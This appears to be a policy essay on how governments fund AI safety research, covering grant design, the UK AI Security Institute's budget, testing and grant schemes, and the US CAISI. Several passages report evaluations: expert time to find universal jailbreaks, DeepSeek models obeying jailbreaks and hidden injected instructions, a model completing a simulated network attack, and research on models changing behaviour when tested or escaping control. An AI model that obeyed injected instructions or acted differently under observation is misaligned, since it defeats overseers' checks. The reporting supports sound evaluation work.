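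The findings about risk are less certain to apply to AI safety. Many AI experiments take hours or days, while animal experiments can take months, so an AI researcher can fail several times within a one-year grant. In Myers and Tham's survey, longer grants encouraged risk only among tenured professors, and much AI safety research happens in companies, charities and government institutes that don't offer tenure. Azoulay and colleagues judged research by citations, and a heavily cited paper on AI safety may not have made any system safer.

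Myers and Tham's survey is the main exception to the focus on biomedicine, since it included 703 professors in engineering, mathematics and related fields. Professors' choices between money and time often depended less on their field than on whether they needed equipment or had access to other funding.

### The case for fast money

AI systems can fall out of use before a five-year plan to study them ends. Even a successful first application to the NIH typically takes 8 to 20 months from deadline to funding. At that pace, a proposal on language models due in March 2022 would have been funded between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and November 2023. The applicants would have designed their experiments for models that few people still used by then.

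People who expect very capable AI within a few years have a further reason to prefer fast funding, because research that finishes after such AI arrives comes too late to help make it safe. If there is a 20% chance each year that it will arrive, a one-year project has an 80% chance of finishing first, and a five-year project has a 33% chance (0.8⁵). For the same money, the five-year project would have to be about 2.4 times as valuable to be the better choice. If the yearly chance is 5%, it would have to be only about 1.2 times as valuable.

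This calculation understates the value of long projects because it treats them as producing nothing until the last day and their results as worthless afterwards. Some results also stay useful longer than others. A good method for finding one model's weaknesses may still work on its successor, even though a list of those weaknesses may be out of date by then.

Gaps in funding also do more harm if very capable AI is coming soon. If a trained researcher leaves because a grant is three months late, there may be no time to train a replacement. Someone who expects such short timelines therefore has good reason to want secure salaries for today's researchers, and less reason to pay for new doctorates.

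Fast Grants, the best-known experiment with rapid grants, began during the Covid-19 pandemic. In March 2020, according to Fortune (2023), scientists were waiting to hear whether they could use their existing federal grants for work on the virus. Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, and the economist Tyler Cowen set up the programme to get money to them sooner. Inside Philanthropy's *Fast Money* says that scientists at academic institutions could ask for $10,000 to $500,000 for work that might help within six months, and that reviewers decided within 48 hours. It also says that recipients could spend the money as they chose, but had to post their results publicly before peer review.

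The programme opened about ten days after its founders thought of it. RealKM (2021) reports that the founders expected a few hundred applications at most and received 4,000 serious ones within a week. In 2020 they raised over $50 million and made more than 260 grants, averaging very roughly $190,000 each.

The founders of Fast Grants later asked recipients what difference the money had made. In Marginal Revolution's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021), Cowen reports that 64% said the work would not have happened without it, and 32% said it had sped their work up by "a few months". One grant went to SalivaDirect, a Covid test developed at Yale. The university had an endowment of over $30 billion, but its School of Public Health had not provided money in time.

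If the 64% figure is right, most of the work Fast Grants funded would not have happened without it. But recipients have a reason to speak well of a funder, and the survey had no comparison group. Following up with rejected applicants would have been a better test, since some probably found money elsewhere and did the work anyway.

Fast Grants also had advantages that an AI safety programme might lack. It accepted only scientists who were already leading research on Covid, so reviewers could rely on their records. Years of slower funding had also paid for much of these scientists' training and equipment. AI safety has fewer established researchers, and reviewers who decide quickly based on reputation would tend to overlook newcomers.

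### Long support for people, short cycles for projects

A funder can guarantee salaries for several years and keep separate money for projects, which it awards within weeks of an application. The salaries protect staff from gaps in funding, and the project money pays for computing power or tests of newly released models. Researchers with multi-year salaries also need permission to change topics, or they will be stuck with their original plan.

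In 2015 one of the NIH's institutes introduced the Maximizing Investigators' Research Award, which gives scientists more freedom to change direction and less paperwork. Myers and Tham estimate that it lasts about 30% longer than the usual grant and provides 10–20% less money in total, which works out to roughly a third less per year. Some scientists were happy with the trade, while others warned that laboratories might have to lay people off. A government that copied the award would need to keep the yearly amount high enough to pay the existing team.

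*Designing Scientific Grants* (Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser, 2024) recommends paying in stages. A funder can start with a small sum and add more if the work goes well. This fits Myers and Tham's finding that small grants encourage new directions and large ones encourage expansion. Paying in stages also limits the loss when a new AI model makes a project pointless.

However, staged grants need quick decisions. If the first stage lasts 12 months and the funder takes eight to decide on the second, the team has to apply after four months, when it may have little to report. If it waits for results, it risks the kind of funding gap that Tham and colleagues studied. A funder that can decide in a month could let the team work for ten months before applying and still tell it the decision a month before the first stage ends.

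Governments can also protect a group by giving it two grants that expire in different years. Two grants of $250,000 a year cost the same as one of $500,000, but a late renewal threatens only half the payroll. The NIH evidence for this is indirect, because laboratories with several R01s also had more than twice as much NIH money as those with one.

A government that funds researchers' salaries for many years risks paying someone whose work has stopped being useful. It can limit this risk by reviewing each person halfway through and giving a year's notice if it decides to stop. HHMI recently extended its awards from five years to seven despite this risk.

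## What can a government's own research institute do?

A state research institute pays its scientists from its own budget, so they don't have to win a new grant every few years. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, calls UK AISI the best-funded government agency that regularly tests the most advanced AI models. Other governments have also studied UK AISI more closely than any other institute when setting up their own.

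### How Britain built its institute

In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, named after the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Soon afterwards Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street. He told the New York Times that the pace of AI development had surprised even them. In June he appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair the taskforce, which concentrated on safety. That November, at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park, Sunak announced that a permanent institute would continue the work.

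The government could move this fast because setting up a team inside an existing ministry needed no new law. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* describes UK AISI as a directorate, or division, of DSIT, the science and technology ministry. Ministers can also move a directorate easily. In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT and divided up its work. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) lists UK AISI among the teams that moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government.

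The AI Security Institute describes itself as "a startup in the government", and it departs furthest from normal civil-service practice in hiring. Its job advertisements divide the salary into an ordinary civil-service base and a "technical talent allowance", which can be larger than the base for senior researchers. This lets the institute pay an engineer far more than a civil servant of similar rank without changing the pay scale for everyone else. It recruits from universities, AI companies and the intelligence services. The institute says its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and its interim director was chief AI officer at GCHQ, the electronic intelligence agency.

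In June 2023 Sunak said that the three companies had promised Britain early or priority access to their models for safety research. The institute now tests leading systems before and after release, tells ministers and allied governments what it finds, and publishes some of the results.

Its staff also do their own research and advise policymakers. They study the use of AI in cyberattacks, the strength of companies' safeguards, alignment, and "control" (ways of overseeing a model that may not have the aims its developers intended). Other teams study whether models could copy themselves or evade human control, how models influence people, and how society can withstand the harm they cause. The institute also gives grants to outside researchers.

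### What it costs

DSIT (2025) planned to give the institute £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years, enough "to maintain current operations". This is a 9% cut in 2026/27. If prices rise by 2% a year, £60 million will buy about 6% less in 2029/30 than in 2026/27. The four-year total of £240 million is about 0.4% of what DSIT planned to spend on research and development over the same period.

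The plan changed on 24 October 2026, when HM Treasury promised UK AISI an additional £120 million (*Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The Budget confirmed the sum four days later (Koopman, *Budget 2026*, 2026). HM Treasury said that new money for another body, the AI Economics Institute, would cover three years, but it did not say what period UK AISI's would cover.

If the £120 million covers the three financial years from April 2027, the institute's budget will rise from £60 million to £100 million a year. If the institute has to spend the £120 million in one year, its budget will triple and then fall back, and it will have to hire people it cannot keep. Roughly the same thing happened to American medical laboratories after the NIH's budget stopped growing.

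The institute has more than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations staff. The New York Times put the whole workforce at roughly 100 in May 2026, so one of the counts is probably a little out of date. Even if 100 researchers all earned the usual maximum of £145,000, their salaries would total £14.5 million, or 22% of a £66 million budget. The rest has to cover pensions, payroll taxes, other staff, computing and grants. Paying each of those researchers another £50,000 would cost only £5 million plus taxes and pensions, so the limit on pay probably depends more on what a government is willing to be seen paying than on what the institute can afford.

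### Three pieces of research

In 2025 the institute published *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which found that chatbots can change people's political opinions. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, and compared their opinions before and after. Extra training in persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made them up to 27% more persuasive. Both increased persuasiveness more than using a larger model or tailoring the arguments to the person. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

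Few university groups could pay for an experiment of this size, and an AI company would have little to gain from publishing it. However, the participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot about politics, and people who can end the chat whenever they like may be harder to persuade.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it withheld from the public for fear that people would use it to find and exploit flaws in computer networks. UK AISI ran Mythos ten times on the 32-step simulated attack on a company's network. It completed the attack three times and got through 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. Nobody was defending the simulated network, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The test therefore gives good evidence that Mythos can plan and carry out a long attack, but much weaker evidence that it could break into a well-defended company's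 network.

The institute also measures how long its experts need to get past a model's safeguards. In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it compared two unnamed models released six months apart. The experts looked for a "universal jailbreak", a single method that gets a model to answer a wide range of forbidden questions, in this case about biological weapons. They needed about ten minutes for the earlier model and more than seven hours for the later one.

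This result is more useful than a report that the experts broke into both models, because it shows that developers can make an attack much harder. But the time an attack takes is a rough measure, since the experts get better with practice and safeguards that work in one subject may not work in another. In 2026 the red team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model, but that doesn't mean its safeguards were weaker than those of the model that took the team seven hours to break on biology.

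### The American institute

The United States announced an AI safety institute at the same time as Britain, in November 2023, and put it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and made it the main point of contact for companies that want the government to test their models. It also develops voluntary standards, tests AI systems for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and assesses systems from rival countries. Lutnick's list of its duties did not include alignment research, which is a large part of UK AISI's work.

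UK AISI's £60 million is about $80 million at the exchange rate in The Indian Express, or eight times CAISI's $10 million for 2026. If each CAISI employee costs $250,000 a year in salary, benefits and office expenses, $10 million pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for computing. An institute of that size has to rely on expertise from other agencies. In 2024 CAISI set up a joint taskforce with the defence, energy and homeland security departments, among others, to test models for national security risks.

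CAISI can still produce useful evaluations. In September 2025 it published a comparison of three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with four American ones. Under a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. When the testers hid hostile instructions in material the models were working on, the DeepSeek model was on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow them.

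CAISI could test DeepSeek's models without the company's permission because anyone can download them. Choosing DeepSeek also suited a government that wants other countries to buy American AI. That doesn't make the results wrong, but it is a reason to run the same tests on American models and publish the results in the same detail.

Britain and the United States launched their AI safety institutes at the same summit, and Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore later formed similar bodies. Governments adopted the shared label before they had agreed on what such a body should do. Each fitted its institute into its existing institutions, so Britain's grew out of a taskforce backed by the prime minister and America's out of a standards agency. A government that wants its own institute must first decide between a research laboratory and a small testing office, because a laboratory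 costs several times as much.

### What a place inside government adds

UK AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States that received Mythos for safety testing. It also works with the security agencies. In the UK government's *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026* (2026), the minister told a cybersecurity conference that the state has classified intelligence that industry cannot replicate. UK AISI may therefore be the best place for a developer to find out whether its model would help a terrorist make a weapon.

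The institute published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model. It could do so because its staff were already on the payroll and had built the simulated network. A university group that first had to apply for a grant would have needed months, even with a fast funder. The institute may also have started working with the model before the announcement, so the testing could have taken longer than six days.

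Its researchers are also close to the people who make decisions. In May 2026 Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, was also the prime minister's adviser on AI. The security minister mentioned the Mythos test in his speech the same month the test came out. It is much harder to tell whether ministers decided anything differently as a result, because a minister can cite a test in support of a policy he already favoured.

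In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Britain's AI minister argues that governments need institutions with deep expertise as well as laws (Narayan, 2026). He compares the present with 1833, when Britain appointed its first four factory inspectors. Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in mills, but they achieved little because the state had nobody capable of enforcing them.

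The history supports his point about expertise, since nobody can write a sensible rule about testing AI models without knowing how to test one. But the inspectors could also enter a mill without the owner's consent, and UK AISI, though it has the expertise, has no comparable power.

### Access without legal power

Companies give UK AISI their models voluntarily. A company that disliked the institute's findings could delay access to its next model, offer less time for testing, or stop cooperating. This gives the institute a reason to be tactful, even if no company makes a threat. The government also wants other things from the same companies. On the day it renamed the institute in February 2025, it announced an agreement with Anthropic about using AI in public services and the wider economy.

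The institute argues that it can achieve more through cooperation than its lack of legal powers would suggest. It claims on its website to have "privileged access" to companies' approaches to development and to support their decisions about safety. That access doesn't extend to how companies train their leading models, which makes it harder for testers to tell whether good behaviour in a test is likely to last.

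Legislation could require companies to hand over their models before release, and Narayan promises to legislate "wherever necessary". Such a law would protect the institute from losing access altogether. But companies might then supply only the model and the required documents, and stop giving the informal help that makes testing quicker. If Britain passed such a law, it would do best to keep the voluntary arrangements as well.

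### Research, testing and security

Each new model needs testing, and this work can crowd out research that has no deadline. Suppose a full test takes ten people three weeks. Testing fifteen models a year would then take those ten people 45 weeks, about a full working year. If the number of models doubled and each test took twice as long, testing would occupy about 40 people, a large share of the institute's technical staff. The government is also adding other duties. Part of the new money is for developing technical standards, and Narayan wants the institute to play a significant role in the international discussion of them.

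Some research and testing support each other, which weakens this objection. For example, the institute studies whether models recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour. If they do, a reassuring test result may be worth very little, so testers need this research too. The institute also gives away many of its testing tools, including the software package Inspect, so outside researchers can do some of the testing. Alignment research is more likely to lose resources to testing, because a method that might work in five years will not help with the model coming out next month. One way to protect it would be to give it a budget and staff that managers cannot move to testing.

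Another worry is that security will push out research on other kinds of harm. When the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* described a focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", according to the announcement.

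Peter Kyle, the technology secretary at the time, said that the institute's work would not change, and Hogarth said that it had focused on security from the start. The institute's later work mostly supports them. It still lists alignment, control and human influence among its subjects, and the persuasion study came out after the change of name. But excluding bias is a real limit, because software that wrongly refuses people jobs or benefits also causes harm. A government that wants research on bias will have to pay another body to do it.

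### Keeping the staff

Some of the researchers who gave up far higher pay at AI companies call their time at the institute a "tour of duty". The phrase is apt, because the institute gets excellent people for a few years at a fraction of their market salary and expects many of them to then leave.

A public job can cost someone in this field a lot of money. Hogarth was an early investor in Anthropic, and he sold his stake to avoid a conflict of interest after taking his public job. The company was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023, and by May 2026 it looked likely to reach $900 billion. Matt Clifford, who was the prime minister's AI adviser, has since moved to Anthropic, where he leads international affairs.

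A former government tester who joins a company may improve its safety work, and people who have worked on both sides make cooperation easier. But a test of dangerous biological knowledge takes a long time to design, and someone who leaves after two years takes much of that experience along. The institute can limit the loss by having several people share each important test and write down how they do it. Because the institute relies on interesting work to make up for lower pay, turning it into a routine testing office would probably drive away its best researchers first.

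After Burnham abolished DSIT, Hogarth warned that civil servants also leave when governments reorganise them at random, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. Clifford called the decision "a big mistake" that would waste time. The same article cites an estimate by the Institute for Government, a British think tank, that setting up a new department initially costs at least £15 million, and considerably more in lost productivity.

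The move also has an advantage for UK AISI, since the Cabinet Office is closer to the prime minister and now leads on AI strategy. Nobody has yet published figures on how many staff left because of the move.

### What stays secret

UK AISI often has little choice but to keep research private. Publishing the prompts that got a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax would help anyone who wanted to make it, and a company that has not yet fixed a weakness has good reason to ask the institute not to disclose it.

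But when the institute keeps a result secret, other scientists can't check it and may spend months repeating the work. The public also can't tell whether the institute is withholding a finding because it is dangerous or because it would embarrass a company or a minister. Secrecy therefore weakens the public-good argument for funding the research.

The institute tries to publish what it can without helping attackers. Its report on safeguards gave the hours its experts needed to get past them, but left out their method and the models' names. Other researchers can learn from this that safeguards are improving, but a customer can't use it to choose the safer of two products. The institute could publish more details once a developer has fixed a weakness, as security researchers commonly do with software flaws. Where a weakness can't be fixed, an independent panel with security clearance could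 check the work and report whether it was sound.

### The AI Biosecurity Lab and other new bodies

Britain's October 2026 package included money for several other specialist organisations. Reid interprets it as part of a strategy to create institutions outside existing departments to study, monitor and use AI, although UK AISI itself is part of a government department.

| Organisation | Money announced | Task |
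|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | £120 million extra | Test AI systems, do research and develop technical standards |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million | Use AI to detect and monitor biological threats |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | Use AI to find weaknesses in the computer systems of critical infrastructure and the wider economy |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40 million | Detect and respond to AI systems that act outside their intended controls |
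| AI Economics Institute | £23 million extra over three years | Study how AI affects jobs, productivity and living standards |

The AI Biosecurity Lab is the closest thing to a new institute modelled on UK AISI. It accounts for £100 million of a £165 million biosecurity programme, and the rest will pay for monitoring outbreaks and developing medical countermeasures against dangerous microbes. OpenAI and Anthropic will add credits for using their models worth up to £200 million, twice the lab's public funding.

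UK AISI tries to find out whether a model will help someone make a biological weapon, while the lab will try to detect biological threats early, whatever their cause. Only part of the lab's work is AI safety research in the strict sense, because an outbreak may have nothing to do with AI. But detection would help if a model's safeguards failed, or if someone used a freely downloadable model with no safeguards left.

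The National Agentic Security Unit, which Koopman reports was new on Budget day, is closer to UK AISI's existing work. The institute studies how AI systems might escape human control, and the unit will have to detect and respond to any that do. Splitting the work this way could free the institute's researchers from handling emergencies, but it could also leave the unit without the people who understand the problem best, unless the two share staff. All five organisations need specialists in advanced AI, and the new ones can find them most easily at UK AISI.

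## How do grants to outside researchers work?

Most people who could contribute to AI safety research will never work for a government institute. They have university posts, work for charities, or study a useful subject such as economics. A grant pays them to do a project where they already are. UK AISI opened three grant schemes between October 2024 and July 2025.

| | Systemic Safety Grants | Challenge Fund | Alignment Project |
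|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | October 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
| Money | £4 million in the first phase | £5 million | £15 million at launch, later £27 million |
| Each project | Up to £200,000 | £50,000 to £200,000 | Usually £50,000 to £1 million |
| Who could lead a project | Organisations in the UK | Universities and non-profits in any country | Universities, non-profits and companies in any country |
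| Applications | Over 300 | Over 100 in the first three months | Over 800 |

The Systemic Safety Grants funded work on protecting society and its infrastructure as AI spreads, which the AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024) contrasts with making the models themselves safer. The Challenge Fund covered both kinds of work, including misuse and human oversight, and the Alignment Project covered alignment and control.

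### From proposal to decision

UK AISI relied on two parts of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder, to run the review for its Systemic Safety Grants. According to the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience*, more than 150 outside reviewers cut over 300 applications to 82. An expert panel then assessed those, and UK AISI chose 20, so about one applicant in 15 got a grant.

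The rules also let the organisers pick part of the shortlist at random. Reviewers can usually spot the best and worst proposals more easily than they can rank the ones in between. A lottery among the middle group saves time and gives unknown applicants the same chance as famous ones. One of the scheme's aims was to fund "groups we have little awareness of or so far underestimated".

UK AISI gave its own staff a larger role in the Challenge Fund. Applicants first sent a short expression of interest. If the institute shortlisted it, one of its researchers became the applicant's "research sponsor" and helped turn the idea into a full proposal.

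In *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, the UK government promised to announce successful projects within 12 weeks. But the AI Security Institute's *AISI Challenge Fund* allowed up to 12 weeks for the shortlist and another 12 for the final decision, with work on the full proposal in between. The institute's later terms, in *Grants*, cut this to two to four weeks for the shortlist, typically two weeks with the sponsor, and up to four weeks for the decision. Even the earlier timetable was quicker than a typical first application to the NIH.

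The Alignment Project kept the two stages and the sponsor but had a single closing date, 10 September 2025, six weeks after it opened. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* limited the expression of interest to 500 words on the problem, 500 on the planned results and 200 on the budget, plus a list of up to five earlier pieces of work. Shortlisted applicants were to hear on 17 September, spend four weeks working with a sponsor, and submit a full proposal by 15 October. The institute was to decide by 19 November.

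A week is very little time to judge 800 proposals. At 20 minutes each, reading and scoring them would take about 267 hours, or seven people working full-time all week. Having a second person score each one would double that. The institute announced the successful projects on 20 February 2026, more than five months after the closing date, though applicants may have heard earlier.

Proposals had to be relevant, feasible, innovative and "actionable", meaning that somebody could use the results, and the team had to look capable of doing the work. Failing any one of these five tests was enough for rejection. The size of the request was not supposed to matter if the applicant could justify it.

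According to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), sponsors could not sit on the panel that assessed full proposals, because they might argue for projects they had helped to write, but they did judge the expressions of interest. The independent panel could reject a proposal that the institute's researchers liked, but it could not consider one they had already turned down. This arrangement makes good use of people who know the field, but it is riskier for applicants who think the institute's approach to alignment is mistaken. A government could protect them by letting outside reviewers add a few proposals to the shortlist.

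Each of the project's funders, which include OpenAI and Anthropic, could also score proposals by its own criteria. However, OpenAI told Business Today that its money would not influence the selection process (*OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*).

About 700 applicants failed at the first stage. The institute gave them no individual feedback but invited them to revise their ideas for a future round. Even two sentences of feedback for each would have taken the reviewers several more days, but without any explanation, applicants can't tell whether their idea was hopeless or was good and needed a clearer budget.

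### Waiting for the money

UK AISI pays its grants in arrears, so researchers spend their organisation's money first and claim it back afterwards. This protects taxpayers from paying for work that nobody did, but it requires every grantee to have savings or a lender.

Under the Challenge Fund's original terms, the institute normally paid only at the end of a project, after approving a final report. An organisation with a one-year, £200,000 grant would have had to pay a year of salaries and computing bills before receiving anything. A large university can do that, but many charities can't. A grant on these terms would not have solved Apart Research's funding shortage in 2025.

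Applicants complained, and about three months after the launch the AI Security Institute's *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund* announced a switch to monthly payments in arrears, to ease the strain on smaller organisations. With the same £200,000 grant, a team now spends about £16,700 in its first month and then claims it back. If the institute takes another month to pay, the team needs about £33,000 in savings, a sixth of what it needed before.

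The payments still depend on milestones, which are pieces of work the team has agreed to finish by certain dates. If an experiment takes two months longer than planned and the institute holds back payment until it is done, the team needs about £67,000 instead of £33,000. Research often runs late for good reasons, so a cautious team has an incentive to promise easy milestones. The institute also has to check every claim, and sixty projects that each claim monthly submit 720 a year.

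The Alignment Project also pays monthly in arrears, but it may make one payment in advance if a grantee has an exceptional need. It would be better to offer this to every small organisation without requiring proof of exceptional need. Paying the first three months of a £200,000 one-year grant in advance puts £50,000 at risk, and the government can deduct that sum from the final payments. The institute already checks applicants' finances and looks for signs of fraud before it signs an agreement, so the extra risk should be small.

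The Alignment Project pays 100% of eligible costs, including a share of office rent and administration. The Systemic Safety Grants usually covered 80% of the full cost of subcontracted work, so someone else had to fund the rest.

### What 800 applications bought

The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the Alignment Project's first round received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. About one in eight applications reached the shortlist, and 59% of those received a grant, giving an overall success rate of about 7.5%.

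The 41 proposals that were shortlisted but then rejected are better evidence of unmet demand than the low success rate, because the institute's own researchers had judged them promising and helped to improve them. The low success rate doesn't prove that the institute turned away hundreds of good projects, since it had invited applications from people who were "just beginning to explore" the field, and some of these applicants probably misunderstood what it wanted.

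In February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute described £27 million as available for alignment research, and by August it reported on its website that it had awarded over £27 million to over 60 projects. That is a mean of about £450,000 per project, though this may overstate the cash that researchers received. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists up to £5 million of credits for Amazon's cloud computing as part of the support. If the £27 million includes all of those credits, the mean cash grant was about £367,000.

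Funding the other 41 shortlisted proposals at the mean of £450,000 would have cost about £18.5 million, less than a sixth of the extra £120 million that the Treasury promised UK AISI in October 2026.

If a researcher costs £120,000 a year, including pension, office and a modest amount of computing, the £27 million pays for 225 researcher-years, or nearly four per project. If researchers cost £200,000, as they might at a non-profit that competes with AI companies for engineers, it pays for 135. Even 135 researcher-years is more than the 100 or so technical staff at UK AISI work in a year. British taxpayers supplied only part of the money, and the rest came from companies, foundations and other governments.

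Applying also took researchers' time. If an expression of interest took three working days and a full proposal another 15, the 800 applicants and 101 finalists spent about 3,900 days in total. At 220 working days a year, that is about 18 researcher-years, or 8% of the 225 researcher-years the grants funded. Unsuccessful applicants spent about 13 of those 18 years.

These times are guesses, but they show why the short first stage was worthwhile. If all 800 had written full proposals, the work would have taken about 65 researcher-years, and the institute could not have found sponsors for them.

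A rejected grant applicant loses only a few days or weeks of work, so researchers without savings can afford to apply. Prize competitions such as the AI Cyber Challenge require much more unpaid work.

### Who can do the work

The Challenge Fund and the Alignment Project accepted applications from abroad. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that the 60 successful projects are in eight countries, so applicants from at least 34 other countries received no funding.

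If a government mainly wants alignment research done, it should fund the best proposal wherever the researchers live, since everyone can use a published method. If it also wants people at home who can advise ministers or later join its institute, it has a reason to favour domestic teams. The Systemic Safety Grants reached a reasonable compromise by requiring a British organisation to lead each project but allowing up to 30% of the money to go to partners abroad.

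Project length matters more for new researchers. The institute recommended 4 to 6 months for grants it funded directly through the Alignment Project, and 6 to 24 months for the Alignment Project as a whole. It also wanted teams to start within about two weeks of signing the agreement. When several people at an online briefing asked how they could recruit anyone in that time, the institute said they could include recruitment in the timetable or ask for a later start.

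Even with this flexibility, short grants favour groups that already have the right staff, because someone who leaves a job for a six-month post has to start looking for another almost immediately. The Alignment Project would pay a doctoral student for work on a funded project, but it would not fund a full four-year doctorate or training costs. It was therefore better suited to bringing established researchers into the field than to producing new ones.

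Most lead applicants needed an employment contract with an organisation that could receive the money. The institute said it would usually find a host for independent researchers. The agreement was with the university, so it ended if the lead researcher moved to another one. American scientists often take their grants with them when they move, and a field with so few experienced people would benefit from the same freedom.

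### What the researchers proposed

The 20 Systemic Safety Grants funded very different projects. Carl Macrae at the University of Nottingham proposed ways to investigate AI accidents and learn from them. A team at Oxford planned to test AI agents that operate a computer on a user's behalf. The research centre of the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, won a grant with a partner to study AI in high-hazard industries. Other projects dealt with hospitals, courts, telephone networks and smart glasses.

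The 20 grants, each of no more than £200,000, covered so many subjects that none got much money. This was partly deliberate, because the institute meant the first phase to identify directions for larger grants in a second phase.

The Alignment Project made bigger grants for more abstract work. Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are applying the economics of incentives and information to AI. A developer can decide what an AI system remembers, which an employer can't do with a worker. The economists want to know whether controlling a system's memory can make its behaviour safer.

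Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying how models learn. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers to improve its performance, but many different settings of those numbers can perform equally well, and developers have little idea which one today's methods will produce. The Stanford team is testing a method whose outcomes should follow a known probability distribution, which might let developers steer training towards safer models.

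LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system called Scientist AI. One part proposes explanations and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little tendency as possible to act on its own.

Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board. The institute says it considers conflicts of interest from the first stage of assessment, and in a small field it would be hard to find advisers with no connection to any applicant. But a funder in this position should publish which advisers stayed out of which decisions.

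All three are exploratory projects that companies have little reason to pay for. The requirement that projects be actionable might have excluded them, so the assessors must have interpreted it broadly.

Replication, which means repeating someone else's experiment to see whether the result holds, would have been harder to get funded. The innovation test required proposals to go beyond "incremental improvements to existing work", and a replication is meant only to increase confidence in an existing result. AI safety needs replications because governments and companies may rely on a method that only its inventors have tested. A funder could reserve a small sum for replications and judge them without the innovation test.

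The descriptions of these projects date from when the institute awarded the grants, so they show what it chose to support, not what the researchers found. At the end of an Alignment Project grant, the team submits a final report, and the institute checks whether the team delivered what it had agreed to. This check is a sensible way to decide whether to make the last payment, but it is less useful for judging research, because a team can deliver every paper it promised without discovering anything important, and a team that abandons its plan for a better idea may miss its targets.

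The rules on publishing also changed. Holders of Systemic Safety Grants own what they produce, but they have to make reasonable efforts to share it with the public and release any software under an open-source licence. The Alignment Project's grantees also own their work and give the project a free licence to use it, but restrictions on publication depend on the funder and the kind of project. Companies could receive venture capital in exchange for a share of the business, and their investors may want to keep a useful method private. Government funding should carry the Systemic Safety Grants rule wherever publication is safe, because open results are a large part of the case for spending public money.

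### When the round is over

When UK AISI announced the 60 Alignment Project grants in February 2026, both the institute and the government said that another round would open that summer. By August, the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* said that applications were closed and that the institute was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants.

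It is unclear whether any of the extra £120 million for UK AISI in October will fund grants to outside researchers. *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, links the money to the institute's testing of powerful models before release and does not mention a new call for grants.

The other two schemes also closed without a regular successor. The Challenge Fund closed on 1 August 2025, less than five months after it opened (AI Security Institute, 2025). The UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely* had put the whole Systemic Safety programme at £8.5 million, which left £4.5 million for later phases after the first £4 million. In August 2025, the institute encouraged unsuccessful first-phase applicants to try the Alignment Project instead. This helped people whose work had some connection with alignment,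 but not someone studying how a hospital should respond when its AI system fails.

A grant round can therefore be a one-off event, like a hackathon. It funds more work and longer projects, but researchers who finish one have no reliable place to apply for the next. The Alignment Project's shortest grants may have ended before the summer round was due. The roughly 740 unsuccessful applicants had been told they could apply again, and some may have spent months improving a proposal for a round that did not open.

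UK AISI gave no reason on the project's website. Its partners may have offered money only once, or its researchers may have been too busy supporting 60 projects to choose more. There is also a case for seeing what the first group achieves before funding another, particularly when nobody is sure which kinds of alignment research work.

Spreading the same money over several years would allow this without closing the scheme. With £27 million, UK AISI could have funded 20 projects a year for three years. A team that missed the first round could have tried again a year later, and the institute could have used early results to choose later projects. But 40 of the 60 projects would have started later, which is a serious drawback if very capable AI is only a few years away.

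A permanent round need not be large. Twenty grants a year at the Alignment Project's mean size would cost £9 million. If the Treasury's £120 million does raise UK AISI's budget to £100 million a year for three years, UK AISI could fund the whole round with 9% of its budget, without money from companies or foundations.

The United States made similar grants through an existing research funder, the National Science Foundation (NSF), which supports university research in most subjects outside medicine. In 2023 the NSF started the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme with money from Open Philanthropy and a related foundation, Good Ventures. That October it announced awards worth $10.9 million (about £8 million), less than a third of the Alignment Project's total.

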